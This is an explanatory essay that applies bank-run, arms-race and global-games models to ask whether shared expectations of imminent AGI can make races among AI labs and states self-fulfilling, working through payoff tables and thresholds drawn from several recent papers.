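# Can shared expectations of imminent AGI start self-fulfilling races among labs and states?

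## What would make an AI race self-fulfilling?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and politicians, executives and journalists often describe the effort as a race, both among the companies and between the United States and China. The prize might be so attractive that every competitor would hurry no matter what the others did. Or each competitor might hurry mainly because it expects the others to. In that second case the race is self-fulfilling, because competitors who expect a race act in ways that produce one. They could have continued to hold back if they had all expected each other to do so.

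### A sound bank and a rumour

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which has plenty of cash and good assets. When a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their money, and the line draws more depositors. Within two days the bank, which would have survived for years without the rumour, is ruined. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. He remarked that this does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

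Another of Merton's examples was an arms build-up. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Merton also noted the reverse, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

Merton also noted that after the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right. He called the result a "reign of error". The failure looks the same whether the bank was sound or unsound, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the bank's condition before the rumour.

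### The bank run in numbers

The parable does not explain why a depositor who knows that the bank is sound would join the line. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows why one might. The bank in its model makes only riskless investments, so bad loans cannot bring it down. It is vulnerable because it owes money on demand while its own money is tied up. In the terms of Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, the bank is solvent (its assets exceed its debts) but illiquid (it cannot quickly turn the assets into cash without a large loss).

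*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a numerical example of the model. One hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the $100 in a project that pays back $2 per dollar if held for two periods, but only $1 if the bank sells after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after the first period, and the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance which depositors will be in which group, and the bank cannot check afterwards. It therefore offers every depositor a choice between $1.28 after the first period and an equal share of whatever is left after the second.

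The early payment of $1.28 is more than the project yields at that point. The extra 28 cents insure depositors against needing cash soon, which is why cautious depositors like the arrangement. They also expose the bank to a run, because every early withdrawal now reduces the share of those who wait. The table shows how much each of them gets.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank must sell | What the rest grows to | Each person who waits gets | Better choice for someone able to wait |
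|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32 | $136 | $1.81 | wait |
| 50 | $64 | $72 | $1.44 | wait |
| 60 | $76.80 | $46.40 | $1.16 | withdraw |
| 79 or more | all | nothing | nothing | withdraw |

The tipping point lies at 56.25% of depositors. Someone who expects fewer withdrawals than that should wait, and someone who expects more should run.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by deviating alone, and this bank has two. In the first, all 75 patient depositors stay. Any one of them who withdrew would get $1.28 instead of $1.81, so nobody does. In the second, everybody runs. The bank can pay 78 people in full, which uses up nearly all its money. A depositor who runs has a good chance of getting $1.28, while one who stays gets nothing, so nobody stays. Only the depositors' expectations differ between the two equilibria, since the depositors, the bank and its assets are the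 same in both.

This is a subtler thing than Merton's rumour. His depositors were wrong about the bank. In the Diamond–Dybvig model nobody has to be wrong about anything: the belief that matters concerns the other depositors, and if everyone holds it, it is correct. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. The story could start a run even if many readers knew it to be inaccurate, because those readers may still expect others to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything widely seen might do the same, from a bad earnings report to sunspots. (Deposit insurance, the best-known remedy, works by taking away the patient depositor's reason to run.)

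### From deposits to weapons

Economists have long compared arms races to bank runs, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) do in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. A government that does not want an arms race may still prefer to buy new weapons if it believes its neighbour will. There may then be one equilibrium in which both governments arm and another in which neither does, just as a bank can have one equilibrium with a run and another without.

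In the examples of both banks and armies, one actor's doing more of something gives another a stronger reason to do the same, a property economists call strategic complementarity. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, placed some versions of the bank run in a large class of games with this property, along with arms races and the adoption of new technologies. The property does not by itself mean that a contest could be self-fulfilling. The arms race that Milgrom and Roberts analysed has it, yet has only one equilibrium in which both sides arm equally.

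Rivalry can raise spending without making a race self-fulfilling. In a hypothetical example, two labs each spend $10 billion a year on AI, plus half of what they expect the other to spend. If each expects the other to spend $40 billion, both will spend $30 billion, which is less than expected. If they then expect $30 billion, they will spend $25 billion, and so on down to $20 billion, where expectation and spending match. If they had started by expecting nothing, their spending would have risen to the same $20 billion. Rivalry doubles each lab's spending, but no change in expectations could keep it at $40 billion or $10 billion. A bank run is different because a depositor's best choice switches from staying to withdrawing once they expect enough others to withdraw, so either outcome can last. A race is self-fulfilling in this sense only if restraint would also have lasted once everyone expected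 it.

### The players and their choices

The companies racing to build AGI include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The governments involved are mainly those of the United States and China. The race between companies and the race between states may not be equally real, so it is worth considering them separately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the two countries began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

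In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define an actor as racing if its decisions about AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such an actor avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and it tries to slow its competitors' work. In an official American proposal of this kind, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models a company's choice as dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

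Restraint can mean slowing down rather than stopping. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked for capabilities to advance slowly enough that work on the risks could keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast. Game theory usually reduces the range of possible speeds to two choices, where racing means developing as fast as possible and restraint means holding to a slower, safer pace.

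People who expect AGI within a few years have what the field calls short timelines. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have dropped quickly since then, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. The heads of the labs were ahead of this trend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that human-level AI is "probably three to five years away", and Amodei as writing that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026".

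### Three claims about belief and the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions in the usual case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; it matters a great deal who that is; and somebody else is already racing or is likely to start. Discussions of a self-fulfilling AI race tend to confuse the first assumption, which is a belief about a technology, with the fourth, which is a belief about people. In doing so, they also tend to confuse three separate claims.

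One claim is that, as in a bank run, a lab does better by racing if it expects its rivals to race, but better by holding back if it is confident that they will too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of AI firms with something like this structure. Firms in the model may prefer a slower and safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. If one of them can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too.

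An AI race is self-fulfilling only if labs change their pace when their beliefs about each other change. A lab would speed up after learning that a rival had, even though its view of the technology and its sales had not changed. It would be stronger evidence if a lab slowed down after getting solid evidence that its rivals had. Labs' statements that they are willing to slow down are weaker evidence than their conduct, because even a lab that intends to carry on would like its rivals to slow down. Merton's definition also requires the prophecy to be false at the start, so the feared rival must not have been racing when the fear arose. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" and warn the United States against provoking a race. The pattern to look for would be Chinese decision-makers speeding up development in response to an American acceleration.

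A different claim is that believing AGI will arrive soon makes it arrive sooner. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how pictures of a future technology shape what people do now. Promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive in AI.

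A single lab without rivals could sustain this loop if its investors believed in short timelines. A forecast of AGI's arrival date may also be only partly self-fulfilling. If AGI would arrive in 2045 when nobody expected it early, a confident forecast of 2030 might attract enough investment to bring it forward to 2038. The world would then have seven fewer years to prepare, even though the forecast was wrong. Supporting the claim that such forecasts speed up AGI would require evidence that investment rose after forecasts shortened, not merely after products improved or sold well, and that the additional money produced capabilities sooner. A forecast of imminent AGI might instead frighten governments into restrictions that delay it, making the forecast what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

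The final claim is that labs and states would race at full speed whatever they expected of their rivals and whenever they expected AGI. This doesn't make beliefs irrelevant, since no company invests without some belief about its returns. But being ahead might be worth so much that an actor would race even if it were sure that all others would hold back. Or ordinary commerce might be enough to drive the race, with each better model finding buyers next quarter and AGI as the eventual result of these improvements. Amodei himself attributes the danger of a "race to the bottom" to commercial incentives. If this claim is right, spending should follow revenue, the price of computing and technical results, and should not change if actors are reassured about their rivals or if timelines generally lengthen.

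We would expect labs to hurry under any of these claims, so we cannot decide among them by observing that labs are hurrying. Nor does this show that labs benefit from hurrying. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet compares the situation to a hall full of champions playing fierce chess at an event that is not a chess tournament, because all the prizes are for checkers.

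Changes in belief reveal more about what drives a race than the race itself does, especially when only one belief changes. Suppose every lab became certain that its rivals would keep to a slower pace, while expected timelines stayed as short as before. The labs should slow down if they were racing because they expected their rivals to race, and carry on if the race does not depend on belief. The investment loop gives no clear prediction in this case, because investors still expect AGI soon. Now suppose instead that confidence in early AGI collapsed, but each lab still expected the others to press ahead. The investment loop would run in reverse, with capital leaving and AGI moving further away. Labs driven by ordinary commerce would barely change what they do. Labs that race because their rivals do would have to reconsider how much coming second mattered if AGI was decades away.

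## Is the AI race a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

A race can be self-fulfilling, like a bank run, only if each player's best choice depends on what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the others do, even though all the players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a coordination game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, players do best by matching the others, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, though everyone prefers mutual restraint.

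People who argue for speed usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks arms control would be "extremely unstable" because either side could easily break out and race ahead. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI already amounts to using it. A country that holds back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The post responds to both with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Like several of the works below, it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but the same reasoning applies to AGI that is powerful enough.

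### Four payoffs and a tipping point

Two players each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If there is a race, the winner loses control of its AI with probability p, and both players get D, the payoff from catastrophe. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's AI matters, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one.

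The table gives one player's payoffs for W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. With these values, losing is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing.

| Player | Rival | Payoff | At p = 5% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| races | holds back | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| races | races | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| holds back | races | (1 − p)L + pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

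At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.50 rather than 0) or races (−0.45 rather than −1.40), but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. At 20% it is a coordination game. A player that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since racing alone would yield −1.00, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race.

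The switch comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, so that (1 − p)W + pD = 0. Solving for p gives the crossover:

p* = W / (W − D)

With these numbers, the figure is 10%. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only if catastrophe is no worse than losing.

L does not appear in the formula. However terrible losing would be, fear of it gives a player a reason to race only if the rival races, because otherwise there is no race to lose. A player can thus have a predatory motive, the gain from racing against a rival who holds back, and a preemptive motive, the gain from racing against a rival who races. The prisoner's dilemma requires both, but the coordination game has only the preemptive motive, which depends on what the player expects the rival to do.

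The game can also stop being a dilemma when the risk is low. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, say W = 2 and L = −1, an even chance of winning is attractive in itself. Below a risk of about 5%, both players would then prefer racing each other to both holding back, so neither would want an agreement.

### Does holding back make anyone safer?

In this model, the risk of catastrophe is p whether one player races or both do. Once a rival races, holding back doesn't lower that risk, so a player may as well try to win. The post's author notes in a comment that this changes if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

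The following calculation is not the post's. Suppose each project carries its own independent risk p of catastrophe. At p = 20%, the chance of catastrophe when both race rises from 20% to 36%. Racing now yields −3.24 against a rival who races, while holding back still yields −2.60, so holding back becomes the better choice even in that case.

The threshold at which racing stops being the better choice depends only on cases where the rival's project stays under control, because otherwise the player's choice does not change its payoff. In those cases, holding back yields a certain −1. Racing yields 0 on average if the player's own project also stays under control and −9 if it does not, which happens with probability p. Racing is therefore better only when 9p is less than 1, or p is below 1/9 (about 11%). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a coordination game between 10% and 11%.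 Above 11%, restraint is dominant, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

Expectations would therefore matter in a band only one percentage point wide. The band would widen to 10–22% if a second project added half as much risk as the first, and would cover everything above 10% if the second project added none. A self-fulfilling race is possible only if AGI is dangerous enough that nobody wants to build it alone and a second project adds little to the danger.

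*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), is the best-known formal treatment. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, so restraint means slower development, not stopping. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, and the model assumes this loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

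The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. The left side is what a country gains in expected prizes by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%. The gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a coordination game if c is 3. Despite the report's title, its model allows both. Restraint is never dominant in the cases Abraham and colleagues consider realistic, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c whether or not it accelerates too. They list this among the model's limitations, since the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

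Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the bleakest conclusion from the same feature. Tan's players are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates Tan's payoffs. With probability π, the AGI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π, it causes a disaster that reduces each player's payoff by D, a positive number here. Leading also reduces a player's payoff by I.

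- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If S = 0, I = 1 and π = 80%, leading beats following when the prize exceeds 1.25, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if the prize exceeds 3.5 when D is 9, or 23.75 when D is 90. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

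The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following and leaves out the choice of whether to race if the rival would hold back. Tan states that the rival's acceleration is the default in this model, whereas the RAND report covers the choice before a race begins, so the two results are compatible. Tan's result shows how little the size of a catastrophe restrains players who are already sure that the other side will go ahead. The cancellation also fails if a second project brings its own risk, because joining the race then makes disaster more likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise departs from earlier models of research races by assuming that research itself creates a risk of disaster shared by all firms.

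A developer that holds back to work carefully can also reduce the danger, because it may still finish first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states choose between racing and a moratorium. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses to maximise safety is less likely to win, but it carries no risk of causing a catastrophe if it does.

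Roussel and colleagues' formulas give three ranges for two equally capable states, if the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, either both race or both pause, depending on what they expect. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. The middle range, which they call "Trust", is much wider than the one-point band above, so that band's narrowness is not a general result.

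The states may not be equal, however. Suppose one would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses even if the other races, because it would probably still win. The laggard races even if the leader pauses, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Neither state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so reassurance would not help.

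### What is winning worth?

In the oldest formal model of an AI race, teams cannot choose to stay out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams that each choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger depends on "enmity", how much each team minds another's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

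In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, and skipping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in ability. Two teams at full enmity have a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams have an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution. Each case has only one symmetric equilibrium, so a change in expectations could not move the teams to a safer one. The danger comes from the number of teams and how much they dislike losing. Later models kept the trade-off between speed and safety but added the choice to hold back.

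*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would let one state overpower any other. But an AI that could defeat a great power's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and rivals who saw it coming might attack before it was finished. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. The paper concludes that states which put survival first should prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they believed others would.

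They give an example in which the United States decides whether to build superintelligence based on what it expects China to do. The United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for the United States, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, it would do better to hold back.

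(The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* appears to have two numbers the wrong way round. As printed, a state does better by holding back against a racer than by racing, which contradicts the text.)

High stakes alone don't make the race a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they treat domination by a rival as a worst case comparable to extinction. If L and D are equal and W is an equally large gain, the crossover is Ash's 50%. Their argument for a trust dilemma therefore depends on their assumption that states want security rather than conquest, which makes W small. If W were a tenth of L, the crossover would fall to about 9%.

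States may instead want an advantage over their rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues therefore always becomes less secure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a prospective one. The conclusion follows if a government ranks the two dangers in that order.

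Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs within each row matters, not their exact size.

| Payoff to one player | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
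| After counting the gains from deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks alone do not change the game, because this table counts them only when both players race. In the W, L, D and p model, by contrast, the risk to a lone racer turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The third row is still not a coordination game in any useful sense, since racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. The last row is a coordination game, but it relies on benefits that players get only if they manage to deter each other or cooperate; otherwise, the third row applies.

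The doubts about the winner's advantage are more original. If AI improves gradually, the leader might need to be many steps ahead to dominate anyone. Such a lead would be hard to keep. Competitors can learn from the leader's published models, and a rival that feared permanent defeat might sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also judged in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their work. They grant that AI that rapidly improves itself could create a large lead, but expect it would also make losing control more likely.

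These doubts also affect the model's assumption that only the winner's AI matters, which depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else. If the winner can't, racing is less attractive, because winning is worth less, losing is less terrible, and the loser's project can still go wrong. Someone who thinks the first AGI will be decisive therefore has more reason to race and more reason to think that joining a race adds no danger.

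### When the players disagree about the danger

Both the RAND report and the moratorium model assume that the players assess the danger in the same way, but the evidence suggests they do not. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction at 10% or more. Many others evidently put it lower. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or higher, while Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero". With W = 1 and D = −9, estimates like these fall on both sides of the crossover.

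Suppose one lab believes p is 5% and another believes it is 20%, and they agree about everything else. The first is a determined racer, meaning it would race even if it were sure that all others would hold back. The second would prefer to hold back if the first did. If the second knows what the first believes, it races too, because it estimates a payoff of −1.80 from racing and −2.60 from holding back. Proof from inspections that the second lab was holding back would not slow the first, but evidence that AGI was more dangerous than the first lab thought might. If each project carries its own risk, the second lab holds back and the first races alone.

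A government can be a determined racer too. Müller, writing on the same forum, quotes a statement in a US Department of War AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Taken literally, that ranking means a rival's restraint would be unlikely to change the department's decision to move fast.

Such beliefs are harder to infer from conduct. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary of the moratorium model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, infers from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing exceed the costs. That may be so, but states in a coordination game might invest just as heavily.

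Labs can also disagree about whose project is dangerous. Suppose two labs each put the risk of their own project at 5% and that of the other's at 20%. Each would race even if the other held back, because it puts its own risk below the 10% crossover. The disagreement also strengthens each lab's motive to preempt the other. Racing against the other lab improves its expected payoff by 1.55, compared with 0.80 if it thought both projects carried a 20% risk. An outsider who gave both projects the average risk of 12.5% would see a coordination game and recommend that the labs reassure each other, but neither would slow down, because each believes its own project is the safer one.

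## If both racing and restraint can last, which comes about?

In the game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and both players prefer restraint. Baliga and Sjöström note that if this were common knowledge, rational players should be able to settle on the better outcome, perhaps after talking to each other. But labs and states may be unsure how dangerous AGI is or what their rivals want. Even a little doubt about either can rule out one of the two outcomes, often the better one.

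### Two investors with slightly different information

A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the true situation with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents their example, in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 if the other stays out, where θ measures the state of the economy. Staying out is like racing to build AI, and investing is like restraint, because it goes badly for a player who does it alone.

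Suppose first that both players know θ exactly. Each should invest if θ is above 1 and stay out if it is below 0, whatever the other does. In between, the game has two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

Now suppose that each player gets only a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ, and that the two errors are independent. A player whose reading is below 0 expects to lose money even if the other invests, so she stays out. A player whose reading is exactly 0 knows that the other's reading is equally likely to be above or below 0. She therefore thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will stay out, which makes investing worth at most −0.5, so she stays out too. So does anyone whose reading is only a little above 0. Players with slightly higher readings must then consider that the other may be one of those who stay out, and the same reasoning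 applies to them.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading below which nobody invests rises from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36, and approaches 0.5. The same argument works downwards from 1, where investing is the best choice whatever the other player does. The reading above which everybody invests falls to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, and also approaches 0.5. Game theorists call this the iterated deletion of dominated strategies. Each round discards the choices that a player could not justify with any belief about the other player that is still reasonable. The only strategy that survives is to invest if your reading is above 0.5 and otherwise stay out.

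Smaller errors require more rounds but lead to the same cutoff. If the standard deviation were 0.01, a player with a reading of 0.3 could be almost certain that θ was between 0.25 and 0.35. Both players could invest if they knew θ exactly and it was in that range. She stays out anyway because she worries that the other player has a lower reading and is worried about a lower one still, and so on down to a reading at which a player would stay out no matter what. Morris and Shin find it striking that such extreme cases affect behaviour however unlikely the players think them.

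The example also works for a large number of players, with the return to investing equal to θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. The cutoff is again ½, but there is a much simpler way to find it. A player estimates θ from her reading, treats every possible share of the others investing as equally likely, and makes the best choice given those beliefs. Morris and Shin call this belief about the others "Laplacian", after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives the right answer because a player at the cutoff can't tell how her reading compares with everyone else's, so as far as she knows, any share of the others could have higher readings. Morris and Shin claim only that this method predicts what fully rational players would do, not that it describes how people think.

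The players would all gain if everyone invested whenever θ was above 0, but they do so only when it is above ½. Between 0 and ½, each stays out because the others might, so beliefs about other people still cause the bad outcome. Yet the players could not have avoided it by expecting something better, because an expectation that everyone would invest could not have lasted. A race of this kind would come from mutual fear without being self-fulfilling in the strict sense. Morris and Shin argue that models in which expectations alone choose the outcome owe this feature to two simplifications: everyone knows the situation exactly, and everyone is certain what everyone else will do. (Their own result requires private readings to be accurate compared with what everyone knows publicly, so a public forecast can bring the second equilibrium back.)

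### How sure of a rival does a lab need to be?

In a symmetric game between two players, treating every share as equally likely means assuming the rival is equally likely to take either action. Yildiz explains in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the better choice under that assumption is risk-dominant. The calculations below apply this rule to the AI race and do not come from any of the sources.

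Take W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9 again, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing yields −0.50 if the rival holds back and −1.35 if it races, for an average of about −0.93. Holding back yields 0 or −2.20, for an average of −1.10. A lab with no idea what its rival will do should therefore race, even though both labs would prefer mutual restraint and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. At 20%, the averages are −1.40 for racing and −1.30 for holding back, so restraint is now slightly better. The two choices are equally good when

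p = (3W − L) / (3W − L − 2D)

which is 2/11, or about 18%. Restraint can last once the risk is above 10%, but it is risk-dominant only above 18%.

Unlike the 10% crossover, this threshold depends on L. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, restraint becomes risk-dominant only above 4/13, or about 31%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, the threshold is 40%. Greater fear of losing therefore makes restraint a worse gamble, but it does not change the type of game. The table shows how confident a lab must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same.

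| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing is worth −1 | Confidence needed if losing is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 40% | 17% | 38% |

A lab that dreads losing and puts the risk at 20% would have to be 71% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were less sure, it would race to build something it would not have wanted to build without a rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a similar result in a model of competing firms, which race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

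More players make restraint harder in an AI race because a single racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint. In the investment example, by contrast, the cutoff is the same for any number of players because each additional investor raises the return by the same amount. In the AI race, if losing is worth −1 and a lab treats every possible number of racing rivals, from none to all, as equally likely, restraint is the better choice above 18% with two labs, 23% with three and 28% with five.

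Even above these thresholds, restraint is not assured, because private errors in this model can rule out restraint but never racing. In the investment example, the deletion argument starts from both ends, since investing is dominant at some values of θ and staying out is dominant at others. Yildiz lists the existence of both regions among the main assumptions of the general theory. In the AI race, racing is dominant when the risk is below 10%, so the argument can start there and proceed to higher risks. With small private errors, it rules out restraint until the risk reaches 18%. It cannot start from the other end, because a lab in this model should always race against a racer, even if the risk is 90%.

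Economists met the same difficulty when they applied global games to bank runs. Morris and Shin describe a model by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, who added private errors to Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank. If the bank's investments are bad enough, every depositor should withdraw, whatever the others do. But a depositor who stayed while everyone else left would find nothing remaining for her, so it is harder to see how good the investments would have to be for her to stay. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that some level is good enough. Morris and Shin accept this because they think several natural economic stories could justify it.

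For AI, the extra danger from a second racing project could supply the missing region. If the second project adds half as much risk as the first, restraint is dominant above 22%. The deletion argument can then start from both ends, and the two sides meet at about 13%, so labs race below that level and hold back above it. The extra danger lowers the threshold for restraint from 18% to 13%. It also rules out racing above the threshold, which private errors alone could not do.

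### How a few determined racers can set off everyone else

Labs could also agree about the technology but be unsure of each other's motives, as in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model. Each side's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −c | μ − c |
| Hold back | −d | 0 |

Racing costs c. A side that holds back while its rival races loses d, and a side that races alone gains a small amount μ. Each side knows its own c but not its rival's. Baliga and Sjöström interpret c broadly, and it can include a leader's other priorities, the prestige of having the weapon and the approval of an important constituency. They treat the two sides' costs as independent because many of these factors are specific to one country or leader. They also assume that c is always below d, so a side would race if it were sure its rival would.

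A side whose cost is below μ is a determined racer, because it gains by racing even against a rival that holds back. Everyone else has to weigh the chances. If a side thinks its rival will race with probability q, racing yields (1 − q)μ − c on average and holding back yields −qd. It should therefore race if

c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd

This produces what Baliga and Sjöström call a multiplier effect, in which racing spreads from determined racers to cautious actors who fear them, and then to others who fear those cautious actors. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Baliga and Sjöström's, suppose d is 10, μ is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of possible rivals are then determined racers. That chance of losing 10 is enough to justify racing for a side whose cost is below 0.22, and 2.8% of possible rivals have costs that low. The risk of meeting a racer therefore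 rises to 2.8%, which justifies racing at a slightly higher cost, and so on.

| Step of reasoning | Sides race if their cost is below | Share that races |
|---|---|---|
| Determined racers only | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | everyone |

These are steps in an argument and need not take any time. A side that can follow the argument to the end will race immediately, even if its cost is close to 8 and it would much prefer that nobody raced. Having fewer determined racers only makes the argument longer. If μ were 0.001, there would be one determined racer in 8,000, and the argument would take 20 more steps to cover everyone.

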